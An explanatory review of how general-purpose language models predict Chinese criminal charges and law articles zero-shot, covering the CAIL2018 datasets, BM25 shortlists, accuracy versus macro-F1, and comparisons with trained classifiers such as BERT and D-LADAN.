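# Zero-shot prediction of criminal charges and law articles by general-purpose language models, and when input length calls for retrieval

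## The task, the court data and the scores

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a written account of the facts. In a criminal case, researchers usually try to predict the crime, the article of the criminal code that applies, and the length of the sentence. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of CAIL2018*, trace the idea to statistical studies of court decisions from 1957 onwards. By the late 2010s many researchers were training neural networks on published judgments. Since then they have also tested general-purpose models, meaning large language models such as GPT-4 without special training for law or this task. A test is zero-shot when the prompt contains no solved cases.

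### A found phone

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the task with a case in *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge*. At about eight in the evening on 28 March 2016, a man named Yan picked up a Vivo phone by the roadside near a football stadium. The phone belonged to someone named Xie. From nine o'clock that evening, Yan secretly spent Xie's money several times through Alipay, a Chinese payment app, using a function that allows small payments without a password. He took 3,723 yuan in all. The charge is theft ("larceny" in the paper), and the law article is Article 264 of China's Criminal Law.

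The *fact description* is the account of what Yan did, which the model receives as input. The *charge* is the named crime the court convicts the defendant of, here theft. The *law article* is the numbered provision that defines a crime and its penalty. A *label* is a possible answer, either a charge or a law article.

Matching these facts to Article 264 takes a little legal reasoning. In China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English translation, the article applies to anyone who "steals a relatively large amount of public or private property", and to repeat thieves, burglars and some pickpockets. It does not mention phones or payment apps, and several other articles cover similar conduct. Article 270 covers a person who keeps an object that someone else forgot and refuses to return it, which could apply to the phone but not the money. Article 266 covers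 fraud. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) contains a case under that article in which a person sent the defendant money over WeChat, another Chinese app. Article 196, on credit card fraud, covers using another person's card without permission, but a person who steals a card and then uses it is guilty of theft under Article 264. Yan's case seems to fall under Article 264 because he took the money in secret and Xie never handed anything over.

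The fact description gives some help here. In English translation it contains the words "secretly stole", which is close to giving the answer away.

### What the systems take in

A *trained classifier* is a model fitted on labelled court cases to choose from a fixed set of labels. It scores every label and returns the one with the highest score, so it cannot return an answer outside that set. A general-purpose model writes its answer as text instead.

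Both kinds of model process text as *tokens*, units that are often word pieces or single characters. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. A general-purpose model's window has to hold the instructions, the fact description and any list of charges or articles the researcher includes. The limit can be tight for older trained classifiers. Xu and colleagues limited theirs to 512 tokens, and when a fact description was longer, they kept only its first 255 and last 255 tokens.

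Where a full set of law articles seems too long for the prompt, a researcher can search the set first and pass on only the best matches. Xu and colleagues did this with *BM25*, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query $q$ is the fact description, and each document $d$ is the text of one article:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

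Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the article, $|d|$ is the article's length and $L$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger when fewer articles contain the word. The fraction grows as a word recurs but levels off, and the constant $k_1$ sets how quickly. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the formula corrects for the advantage of long articles. A word that does not occur in an article adds nothing to its score. "Phone" and "Alipay", the most distinctive words in Yan's case, therefore add nothing to the score of Article 264, which contains neither.

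### How charges correspond to articles

Charges and articles do not always match one to one. Theft and Article 264 seem to, as do fraud and Article 266, but the code has many cross-references. A person who connects to someone else's telecommunications line for profit falls under Article 265, but the court convicts and punishes that person under Article 264. A thief who uses violence at the scene to resist arrest falls under Article 269, which refers to Article 263, robbery. For officials who take bribes, Article 385 defines the crime, and Article 386 sets the punishment by reference to Article 383, which contains the penalties for embezzlement. A court that convicts such an official of a single charge may have reason to cite all three articles.

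One article can also cover several crimes. Article 345 covers felling and stealing trees, felling trees in breach of the Forestry Law, and knowingly buying or transporting illegally felled timber.

Charges and articles still correspond closely enough for the articles to help predict the charge. *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (2017) describes a neural network that first picks out the articles that best support a decision and then uses them to predict the charge. A judge in a code-based system would justify a conviction in roughly the same order. Charge and article are scored separately, though, and a model can get one right and the other wrong.

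### CAIL2018 and its filtered versions

The best-known collection of Chinese cases for this task is CAIL2018, named after a competition, the Chinese AI and Law challenge. For *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) started from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, where the Supreme People's Court publishes court documents. They kept only judgments, discarding documents such as notices and decision letters. Because Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, the researchers could use the facts section as the input and extract the results from the ruling with text-matching rules. The input is therefore the court's own account of the facts, taken from the same document that announces the conviction.

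Xiao and colleagues then dropped every case with more than one defendant, because several defendants make prediction much harder. They also dropped charges and articles with fewer than 30 cases, such as insulting the national flag and jailbreak, and removed the first 102 articles of the code, which do not relate to specific charges. That left 2,676,075 cases covering 183 law articles and 202 charges. Each record has the fact description, the relevant articles, the charge or charges, the prison term and the defendant's name. The paper's sample record lists a defendant named Hu, Article 234, a charge of intentional injury and a prison term of twelve months.

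The ten most common charges account for 79.0% of the 2.7 million cases, and the ten rarest account for 0.12%, or about 3,200 cases.

Later researchers seldom use the collection in this form. Xu and colleagues describe the usual filtering. They kept only cases with exactly one charge and one applicable article, then removed every charge and article with fewer than 100 cases. They also removed fact descriptions with fewer than ten meaningful words. They applied these filters to two portions of the data that the competition had released at different stages, producing the datasets called CAIL-small and CAIL-big.

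| | CAIL2018 | CAIL-small | CAIL-big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 1,710,856 | 101,619 | 1,587,979 |
| Test cases | 965,219 | 26,749 | 185,120 |
| Law articles | 183 | 103 | 118 |
| Charges | 202 | 119 | 130 |

CAIL-small lacks 83 of the 202 charges. It starts from a much smaller pool of cases than CAIL-big, so fewer charges reach the minimum of 100 cases. It has 119 charges but only 103 articles, and each case has exactly one of each, so some articles must cover more than one charge, as Article 345 does.

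The one-charge rule removes cases that courts see routinely. *MultiJustice* (2025), a dataset built to include them, gives the example of a defendant who sold heroin near a hospital and, in a separate incident, injured someone in a dispute. The court convicted him of drug trafficking and intentional injury and sentenced him to ten years. The original competition allowed for such cases, since Zhong and colleagues asked contestants for a list of charges and a list of articles. *ChJGBench* (2026), a newer benchmark in which models write whole judgments, collects a separate list of charges for each defendant. CAIL-small and CAIL-big turn the question into a multiple-choice one with a single right answer, which makes scoring simple but changes what a score means.

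### Confusing charges

Some of the remaining labels have legal definitions that differ in only a few words, so models tend to mistake cases of one for cases of another. Researchers call these *confusing charges* (or confusing articles). Zhong and colleagues give robbery and theft as an example, and Xu and colleagues use a group of four bribery articles that differ in two respects.

| | The bribed person is a state official | The bribed person works for a company or other entity |
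|---|---|---|
| Taking the bribe | Article 385 | Article 163 |
| Giving the bribe | Article 389 | Article 164 |

In two of their cases, a man used his position to do a favour and took money, but different articles apply because one man worked for a city bureau and the other for a company. In 2017 a man named Tian, who worked in the land registration unit of a city land bureau, used his position to give someone a blank registration form, forged a file and accepted 25,000 yuan, which falls under Article 385. Between January 2006 and March 2007 a man named Gong, a company manager who signed and settled contracts for unloading coal, used his position to help a team of loaders and accepted 40,000 yuan from its legal representative. His case falls under Article 163, and he was sentenced to twenty-four months.

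Even "company manager" does not fully determine the charge. Under the third paragraph of Article 163, as China Daily translates it, a person on public duty in a state-owned company who takes a bribe is convicted under Articles 385 and 386, like an official. The part of Gong's fact description that Xu and colleagues print does not identify the company's owner. A model that has learned to match "manager" with Article 163 would be right about Gong but would misclassify a manager on public duty at a state-owned mine. The penalties also differ, since a company employee faces at most life imprisonment, while Article 383 allows a death sentence in the gravest cases.

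Xu and colleagues argue that uneven training data can cause confusion even between laws whose texts clearly differ. If the training cases include many people who took bribes and few who gave them, a classifier may ignore the difference between giving and taking, and label givers as takers. It would then confuse the two rows of the table as well as the two columns.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that the model answers correctly. It is the easiest score to read, but on data as uneven as CAIL2018 it depends mostly on a few common charges, so it can be high even when the model does poorly on rarer ones.

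The alternative is to look at each label separately. Take theft. *Precision* is the share of the cases the model called theft that really were theft. *Recall* is the share of the real theft cases that the model called theft. A model can get high recall cheaply by answering "theft" all the time, at the expense of precision, so the *F1 score* combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

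$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a charge with 100 cases counts as much as a charge with 100,000.

Suppose a test set has 100 cases: 94 thefts, 3 bribes taken by officials and 3 bribes taken by company employees. Model A answers "theft" every time, so its accuracy is 94%. Its precision for theft is 0.94 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.97. It identifies none of the bribery cases, so its F1 is 0 for each bribery charge. Macro-F1 is (0.97 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.32.

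Model B gets all 6 bribery cases right but mislabels 6 of the thefts, 3 as bribery by an official and 3 as bribery by an employee. Its accuracy is also 94%, so accuracy doesn't distinguish it from model A, which is useless for anything except theft. Model B's F1 is 0.97 for theft and 0.67 for each kind of bribery (recall 1, precision 0.5), and its macro-F1 is 0.77.

Among the first models that Xiao and colleagues ran on CAIL2018, the one with the best charge accuracy missed most of the rare charges. This model, a convolutional neural network (a type of trained classifier), had an accuracy of 97.6%, but its recall averaged over charges was only 21.4%. An older, simpler method that weighs word counts had a lower accuracy of 94.0% but a higher average recall of 56.2%.

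The competition scored charges and articles by averaging macro-F1 with *micro-F1*, which pools the right and wrong answers for all labels before computing a single F1. (When every case has one label and the model gives one answer, micro-F1 is the same as accuracy.) In the results that Zhong and colleagues report, the top team had a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836 on charges, and 0.958 and 0.781 on articles. Rare labels still lowered the contestants' macro-F1, even with up to 1.7 million solved cases to train on.

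### A reference score from a trained classifier

BERT, a language model from before the current generation, provides a useful comparison for zero-shot scores. Xu and colleagues took a version pre-trained on Chinese text, trained it further on the 101,619 labelled cases of CAIL-small, and averaged ten runs. On the 26,749 test cases, it reached 87.5% accuracy on charges, with a macro-F1 of 85.7 (on a scale of 100), and 83.7% accuracy on law articles, with a macro-F1 of 80.1. It got the charge wrong in about 3,350 cases and the law article wrong in about 4,350.

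Articles were harder to predict than charges, even though there are fewer of them. This may be partly because articles refer to one another, which can make more than one article number plausible for the same charge, but Xu and colleagues do not test this.

BERT is a middling standard of comparison for CAIL-small. The same paper's method, built on a network pre-trained on long Chinese legal documents, reached 90.2% on charges and 86.1% on articles. On CAIL-big, which has more than fifteen times as many training cases and a different spread of charges, BERT's accuracy was 97.1% on both tasks, so the CAIL-small figures don't carry over to other test sets.

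## What counts as zero-shot, and what solved cases and shortlists add

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the usual definition of zero-shot prompting. It sorts prompts by their number of demonstrations, which are worked examples with their answers. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit in the context window (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3). The model's weights don't change, so nothing in one prompt carries over to the next.

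Under this definition, a zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, but it can still include a lot of other help. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled sentences from US court decisions, uses the term for a prompt that defines every label. For Chinese criminal charges, the most important help is a shortlist of likely ones.

### Four prompts

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Shui, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares four prompts, which differ in whether they include a shortlist and whether they include solved cases similar to the new one.

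| | No solved cases | Similar solved cases |
|---|---|---|
| **No shortlist** | Zero-shot open question | Few-shot open question |
| **Shortlist** | Zero-shot multiple choice | Few-shot multiple choice |

For Yan, who found a phone and spent its owner's money, the zero-shot open question would give the facts and ask for the charge. The multiple-choice version might add "theft, fraud, credit card fraud" as options. The model can still answer with a charge that is not on the list, and the researchers count it as correct if it is the right charge. A few-shot prompt would replace the options, or supplement them, with the facts of another defendant who spent a stranger's money through a payment app, followed by the charge in that case.

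Shui and colleagues draw the shortlist from 1,120 solved cases, ten for each of 112 charges. They use BM25 to find the cases whose fact descriptions are closest to the new one, and take the charges from those cases. Their zero-shot prompt lists only the names of these charges, not the cases. It contains no demonstrations, so it is zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' definition.

The system as a whole, however, needs labelled cases to produce the shortlist. A developer working on a criminal code with no published judgments could ask the open question but could not build this multiple-choice version. The shortlist is also a strong hint, since it contained the right charge in 481 of the 560 test cases. Listing every charge in the code would avoid the need for labelled cases, but Shui and colleagues considered hundreds of charges impractical for a prompt.

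Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, made a similar complaint about few-shot tests. Researchers put only a few examples in the prompt but used many more to choose the wording and settings. When Perez and colleagues removed those extra examples, the usual ways of choosing a prompt did much worse, and they concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what models could do with a few examples. Zero-shot scores with a shortlist need the same caution because they measure a language model plus a search over labelled cases. Only the open question measures what the model can do alone.

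### Reasoning steps without examples

A researcher can also change the instruction without adding information about the case or the charges. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The original method was few-shot because the prompt contained hand-written examples of such reasoning. A later version made it zero-shot by replacing the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step".

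Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, adapted this to law. In a legal syllogism, the major premise is the applicable law, the minor premise is the facts, and the conclusion is the judgment. Their prompt explains this in one sentence, gives the case, and asks the model to use a legal syllogism to reach the judgment. It includes no list of charges. They also left out solved cases because an example would reveal a charge name, which would favour test cases with the same charge.

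Jiang and Yang first asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) the plain question on a CAIL2018 test set of about 35,000 cases, and it got only about 30% right. Most of the errors were inexact names, such as "drunk driving" for the Chinese charge of dangerous driving, which also covers overloading and some other conduct. They therefore picked eight common charges on which the model did well, such as theft, fraud and rape, and sampled 100 cases of each.

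| Prompt | All 800 cases | Theft | Robbery | Intentional injury | Negligent serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 64.5% | 92% | 41% | 94% | 7% |
| "Step by step" | 58.8% | 82% | 34% | 89% | 12% |
| Legal syllogism | 68.5% | 94% | 45% | 91% | 15% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the model's predictions worse. Jiang and Yang attribute this to the model going through the facts one at a time and attaching a crime to each. In one case, a man kicked another to the ground and took his phone by coercion. The step-by-step answer was theft and assault. The syllogism led to the correct charge, robbery, which is defined by the combination of force and taking. In another case, the step-by-step answer for a thief who had turned himself in was "theft and surrender". Starting from the law seems to help because the definition of the crime determines which facts are relevant.

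The syllogism prompt got 32 more of the 800 cases right than the plain question did, on charges chosen because the model could already handle them. It did slightly worse on intentional injury and gave some wrong article numbers, such as Article 266 (fraud) for a robbery. The 30% on the wider test set probably better reflects what this model could do with an open question and strict scoring.

Such instructions probably matter less now. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports only marginal gains from the "step by step" sentence in models specialised for reasoning.

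### How the 2023 comparison worked

Shui and colleagues tested all four prompts on the same cases, so theirs is the most useful early study of what each addition contributes. The models they used are now obsolete. These were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to withdraw that September, and three small open models (Vicuna-13B, ChatGLM-6B and BLOOMZ-7B).

The test set had 560 cases from CAIL2018, five for each of the 112 charges. It was a *balanced test set*, in which a rare charge counts as much as a common one such as theft. A model that always answered "theft" would score under 1%.

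For each prompt, the researchers sampled five answers at a fairly high randomness setting (a temperature of 0.8). They then used BM25 again to compare the text of each answer with the 112 official charge names, averaged the scores across the five answers, and took the charge with the highest average as the prediction. An inexact name could therefore still count. For example, "drunk driving" shares a word with "dangerous driving", so this method might well accept an answer that Jiang and Yang had to mark wrong. The researchers also cut long fact descriptions to 1,000 tokens for test cases and 500 for solved cases.

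| Accuracy (%) | Open question | Shortlist | 1 similar case | 4 similar cases | Shortlist + 1 case | Shortlist + 4 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6 | 61.6 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| Vicuna | 28.2 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 44.8 | 19.5 |
| ChatGLM | 41.4 | 55.7 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| BLOOMZ | 49.8 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 51.3 | 32.0 | 26.6 |

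### What the shortlist added

The shortlist helped every model when the prompt contained no solved cases. With it, GPT-4 got 49 more cases right and Vicuna got 110 more. The models that did worst on the open question gained most, except BLOOMZ, which started ahead of ChatGPT and gained least.

In most of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, the shortlist included the right charge. GPT-4 made 202 errors with the shortlist, but only 79 of the 560 shortlists lacked the right charge, so at least 123 of the errors were of this kind. When Shui and colleagues added the missing charge by hand to those 79 shortlists, GPT-4, ChatGPT and ChatGLM improved noticeably on them, while Vicuna hardly improved.

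The shortlist also usually made answers more consistent. The researchers measured consistency by counting how many of the five sampled answers matched the most common one, so three answers of theft and one each of fraud and robbery would score 3. They compared each model with and without a shortlist, once with solved cases in the prompt and once without. Consistency rose in eight of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were BLOOMZ with solved cases, whose accuracy also fell sharply, and GPT-4 without solved cases.

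Shui and colleagues take higher consistency as a sign that the shortlist helps a model recall its knowledge and increases its confidence. That may be right, but a list of a few options would make five answers agree more often even if the model had no legal knowledge. GPT-4's result is also evidence against a close link between consistency and accuracy. When the shortlist was added without solved cases, its accuracy rose by almost nine points while its consistency fell slightly.

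### What the solved cases added

GPT-4 and ChatGPT gained more from two or more similar cases than from a shortlist. GPT-4's best score was 74.5%, with a shortlist and four cases. ChatGPT's best was 70.4%, with a shortlist and three cases, and its score fell to 67.1% when a fourth case was added.

The small models could not use as much material. One similar case helped all three on the open question, but adding more cases mostly did not help further, and they did worse with both cases and a shortlist than with the shortlist alone. BLOOMZ fell from 53.4% with only a shortlist to 26.6% with four cases added.

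Shui and colleagues attribute this to noise. Each added case may have the right charge or a wrong one. ChatGPT was mostly robust to cases with wrong charges, while BLOOMZ's accuracy fell more sharply when they appeared.

A second possible cause is that the prompts became too long for Vicuna, though the study did not test this. Vicuna's score on the open question fell from 51.8% with three similar cases to 35.9% with four, a very sudden drop if noise was building up gradually. Vicuna also breaks Chinese text into more tokens than the other models do, more than twice as many as ChatGLM.

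Solved cases could help simply by showing the model what sort of answer the researcher wants. To test this, Shui and colleagues replaced the similar cases with two ordinary ones involving common charges. They showed the model one or both of these with every test case, whether or not they were relevant.

| Accuracy (%) | No example | One fixed case (each of the two) | Both fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
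| GPT-4 | 55.2 | 49.6 / 48.8 | 50.7 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6 | 47.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Vicuna | 28.2 | 22.7 / 29.4 | 28.4 |
| ChatGLM | 41.4 | 22.4 / 25.1 | 21.4 |
| BLOOMZ | 49.8 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 42.2 |

The fixed cases hardly helped any model, and they lowered GPT-4's score by about five points. ChatGLM's accuracy fell by almost half because it tended to analyse the example along with the test case and answer with the charges of both. The models evidently did not need an example to show what the task was, so the benefit of similar cases must come from their content.

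It is less clear which part of the content helps the model. Shui and colleagues think similar cases activate its knowledge of the relevant law. But each similar case also includes its charge, and in this test the closest case had the right charge 48.0% of the time. A model that tended to copy that charge would also improve with similar cases and gain nothing from fixed ones. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the facts of the solved cases and changing their charges, which the 2023 study did not do.

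*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type on refund, warranty and insurance requests. The researchers gave the models each request with three near-identical past cases and changed only the recorded decisions, from "deny" to "approve". This raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but the researchers detected no such effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

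Yao and colleagues picked requests that DeepSeek had decided both ways, so the effect would probably be smaller on clear cases. Their study also doesn't cover criminal law. Still, copying is a plausible explanation for some of the 2023 gains, since several much newer models do it.

### The retrieval paradox

Shui and colleagues tested whether the charges of similar cases are enough to predict a charge without a language model. They used BM25 to find the 17 most similar solved cases and predicted the most common charge among them. They chose the number 17 on a separate set of cases. This vote scored 57.7%.

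That is higher than any of the five models, including GPT-4, scored on the open question. It is also higher than Vicuna, ChatGLM and BLOOMZ scored with any of the four prompts, even with help from the same retriever. ChatGLM came closest, with 55.7% when given a shortlist. For these three models, adding the language model to the search made the system slower and less accurate. Shui and colleagues call this a paradox because the retriever is supposed to support the model.

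The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the vote used 17 cases and a prompt contained at most four. GPT-4 and ChatGPT still beat the vote whenever their prompts included any retrieved material, scoring between 60.0% and 74.5%.

The researchers then simulated better and worse retrievers for ChatGPT, with one solved case per prompt. They varied how often that case had the right charge, assigning cases with the right charge first to the test cases that were easy for BM25. ChatGPT improved more slowly than the retriever, and past a certain point the retriever's top answer was more accurate than ChatGPT's. Even when the solved case always had the right charge, ChatGPT did not reach 100% accuracy.

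Shui and colleagues conclude that language models make poor use of what they retrieve. I think this is too strong for ChatGPT, which had no information about the retriever's accuracy. Copying the retrieved charge is the best policy when the retriever is always right, but with the real retriever it would have scored 48.0%. ChatGPT scored 60.0% by sometimes predicting a different charge. Readers need the retriever's score on its own to tell how much the model contributes, and this applies to later retrieval systems too.

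### The same labelled cases in a trained classifier

A developer with 1,120 labelled cases could also train a classifier on them. BERT, trained this way and tested on the same 560 cases, reached 68.0%. That is well above GPT-4's 55.2% on the open question and about level with ChatGPT's best result, but below GPT-4's 74.5% with a shortlist and four similar cases. GPT-4 was therefore a slightly better way to use a small collection of solved cases. Accuracy also varied widely between classifiers with this little training data. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, reached 66.4%, but DeBERTa, another model of the same type, reached only 30.9%.

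With the full training set of about 100,000 cases, BERT rose to 89.6% and the other two came within about a point of it. GPT-4's best score was 15 points lower. Shui and colleagues suspect that some of BERT's advantage comes from superficial features of the text, which a classifier easily learns from so many examples and which could bias it. They did not test this on other data, so on this evidence a developer with 100,000 labelled cases from the same courts would have done better to train a classifier.

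### One charge at a time

For each charge the retriever suggested, Shui and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT the article defining the crime and asking whether the defendant was guilty of it, yes or no. If the retriever had missed the true charge, they added it to the suggestions.

ChatGPT answered yes for 529 of the 560 true charges (94.5%), but it gave about 1,940 yes answers in all, of which only 27.3% were correct. On average, it assigned each defendant three or four charges, when the court had convicted on one.

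This is understandable because some charges are easily confused. The facts of a theft can also seem to meet the definition of fraud, and a model given one definition at a time never has to choose which fits better. The multiple-choice prompt requires that choice, and with it ChatGPT gave a single answer and was right 61.6% of the time, even without being given the articles.

Newer models have shown a similar tendency to answer yes. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested ten models on whether French court decisions implicitly relied on a given law. The right answer was yes in 44% of cases, but the models answered yes in 22% to 96% of them, and most did so too often. The researchers had used another model, OpenAI's o3, to select difficult cases, so the tendency might be weaker in ordinary ones.

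### Newer models

Scores on the charge task have risen since 2023. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases. Macro-F1 on charges was 68 for GPT-5.4, 78 for Claude Opus 4.6, 81 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 82 for Qwen3.6-Max and 84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's F1 was 50.5 on the open question and 74.0 at its best. The test sets differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

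It is less clear whether solved cases still help. They mostly do not in general reasoning tasks, where *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that recent strong models did as well or better with no examples, even when the researchers retrieved examples for each question. I doubt this carries over fully to criminal charges, because a similar case hints at the answer as well as showing a method, while a solved maths problem shows only a method that a strong model already knows.

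The legal results are more favourable to examples. *MultiJustice* tested InternLM2, an open model, with one similar case chosen by BM25 as an example. The model's accuracy on charges rose from 55.4% to 61.8% for one defendant with one charge, and from 37.2% to 58.6% for one defendant with several charges. However, the examples came from the test set, so the model saw the answers to other test cases, some of which may have been closely related to the one it had to solve.

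Lu and colleagues tested a solved example, not chosen to resemble the case, on a different question: whether a prosecutor should bring charges or drop the case on one of three grounds. On 100 cases, with eight runs each, the example raised macro-F1 by between 1 and 7 points for four of the five models and lowered it by about 1 point for GPT-5.4. Fixed examples had not helped models name charges in 2023, but one may help here by showing how prosecutors tend to choose among the grounds for dropping a case, which is partly a matter of discretion.

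## Choosing a charge by name and a law article by its text

Shui and colleagues thought that hundreds of charges were too many to list in a prompt. Xu and colleagues listed all 119 charges in CAIL-small, but for the dataset's 103 law articles they used BM25 to shortlist ten for each case. They handled the two tasks differently because a charge has a short, meaningful name, while an article has only a number and a long text.

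Even a model with little knowledge of Chinese law can connect the word "theft" with Yan, who secretly spent a stranger's money, because the word describes the crime. "Article 264" gives only a position in the code, so to use it a model must have learned in training what the article covers or have the text in the prompt.

A list of charge names gives the model the possible answers but not their definitions, which must come from its training. For example, the list in Xu and colleagues' prompt includes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which gives little idea of what a prosecutor has to prove. Article texts contain the definitions but take up much more of the prompt.

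### How well models remember article numbers

*LawBench* (2023), a set of 20 Chinese legal tasks, includes a direct test of this kind of memory. The model gets an article's number, such as Article 257 of the Criminal Law (using violence to interfere with someone's freedom to marry), and has to recite the text. Rouge-L scores the answer from 0 to 100 by how much of the article's wording it reproduces in the right order. GPT-4 scored 15.4 and ChatGPT 15.9. The questions came from many laws, so scores on the criminal code alone may differ.

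Recognising an article's text is easier than reciting it. *LexEval* (Li, Ai et al., 2024), another collection of Chinese legal tasks, includes questions in which the model matches an article number to one of four texts from the Criminal Law and the Civil Code. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested newer models on these questions without solved examples. GPT-4o-mini got 34.5% right, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 68.1%, GPT-5 96.0% and Qwen3-Max 99.3%. Some models therefore get almost no information from an article number alone, while others get quite a lot.

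### The two prompts and their scores

To predict the charge, Xu and colleagues give the model all the charge names and the fact description, and ask for the single most relevant charge. They include no solved cases because they judged that one example for every charge would not fit in the prompt.

In the article prompt, the model receives the fact description and the texts of the ten articles, and must choose the most applicable one. For Yan's case, the paper prints only the first two candidates, Article 236 (rape) and Article 237 (forcible indecent assault). If this is a real shortlist and not an illustration, at least two of the ten articles BM25 retrieved are unrelated to the case.

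The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four small open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared these models with D-LADAN, their own trained classifier. D-LADAN groups law articles with similar wording, such as the two on taking bribes, and learns which details in a fact description distinguish the articles in a group. The table shows results for its basic version, which doesn't include a pre-trained language model.

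| | Charges: accuracy (%) | Charges: macro-F1 | Articles: accuracy (%) | Articles: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.5 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Yi-6B | 40.1 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 34.9 | 24.7 | 46.9 | 36.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.9 | 27.4 | 42.0 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 50.7 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 61.8 | 51.6 |
| D-LADAN | 87.0 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.7 |

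GPT-4 was the best of the six language models on both tasks, but its accuracy was 26 points below the classifier's on charges and 21 points below on articles.

The gap in macro-F1 is wider than the gap in accuracy. On charges, GPT-4's macro-F1 is 11 points below its accuracy, while D-LADAN's is less than 2 points below. Averaged over charges, GPT-4's precision was 53.7 and its recall was 55.9, both higher than its macro-F1 of 49.8. That can only happen if precision and recall were far apart for many individual charges, so GPT-4 must have used some charge names too often and others too rarely.

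A model that confuses one charge with another would produce this pattern. Suppose it labels most bribe-takers as officials, including many who work for companies. The charge for officials then has high recall but low precision, and the charge for company employees has low recall. The paper does not give GPT-4's results for individual charges, so it is unclear which charges GPT-4 overused.

### Are there too many labels?

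Xu and colleagues conclude that language models can handle some classification tasks with few categories but do poorly when there are many, as there are here. The low scores are consistent with this conclusion, but the researchers did not vary the number of categories, and the scores have other plausible explanations.

Accuracy varied widely between models, from 14.5% to 61.0%, although all six had the same 119 charge names to choose from. Xu and colleagues looked at Llama's answers and found that it often failed to understand the Chinese prompts and fact descriptions, so it would probably have done badly even with only five charges. Llama and Yi were also base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

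The gap between D-LADAN and the language models partly reflects the value of labelled data, because D-LADAN was trained on about 100,000 solved cases and the language models were given none. In Shui and colleagues' study, BERT gained more than 20 points from a larger training set, although the number of labels stayed the same.

The prompts also told the models to output only the answer. *GLARE* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, predicted charges and articles better than models that do not, even without retrieved material. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the model to pick out the key facts first and then compare them with each crime.

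Later scores are also evidence against a fixed limit. The number of charges has hardly changed, but the 2026 models that Lu and colleagues tested all had a much higher macro-F1 on charges than GPT-4 had here. In another 2026 test, Qwen-Max matched BERT.

The 2024 results are good evidence that these six models, prompted this way, were a poor substitute for a trained classifier, but weak evidence about generative models in general. A better test would give one model the same cases with 5, 20, 60 and 119 charges to choose from, always including the right one. The wrong charges in each list would also need to be equally easy to confuse with the right one, because theft is easier to tell from rape than from fraud.

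### What Qwen's higher article score suggests

Qwen got 46.9% of the articles right but 34.9% of the charges. GPT-3.5 was also better at articles, by 7 points, and ChatGLM and GPT-4 were better by about 1 point each. Trained classifiers such as BERT and D-LADAN were better at charges than at articles on this dataset.

If articles are harder to predict in CAIL-small, something in the article prompt seems to have compensated for it. The shortlist is an obvious candidate, since Qwen had to choose from 10 articles instead of 119 charges. But the article prompt also contained legal definitions, while the charge prompt contained only names. Qwen may have done better because it could read what each crime requires, and it might have done just as well with the texts of all 103 articles. (Xu and colleagues say these would not fit. The next section examines whether that was true.)

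The pattern does not hold for every model either. Yi's accuracy was 40.1% on charges and 24.2% on articles, and Llama also did slightly worse on articles. These are the two base models, so they may have failed to follow the task when the prompt included ten passages of legal text.

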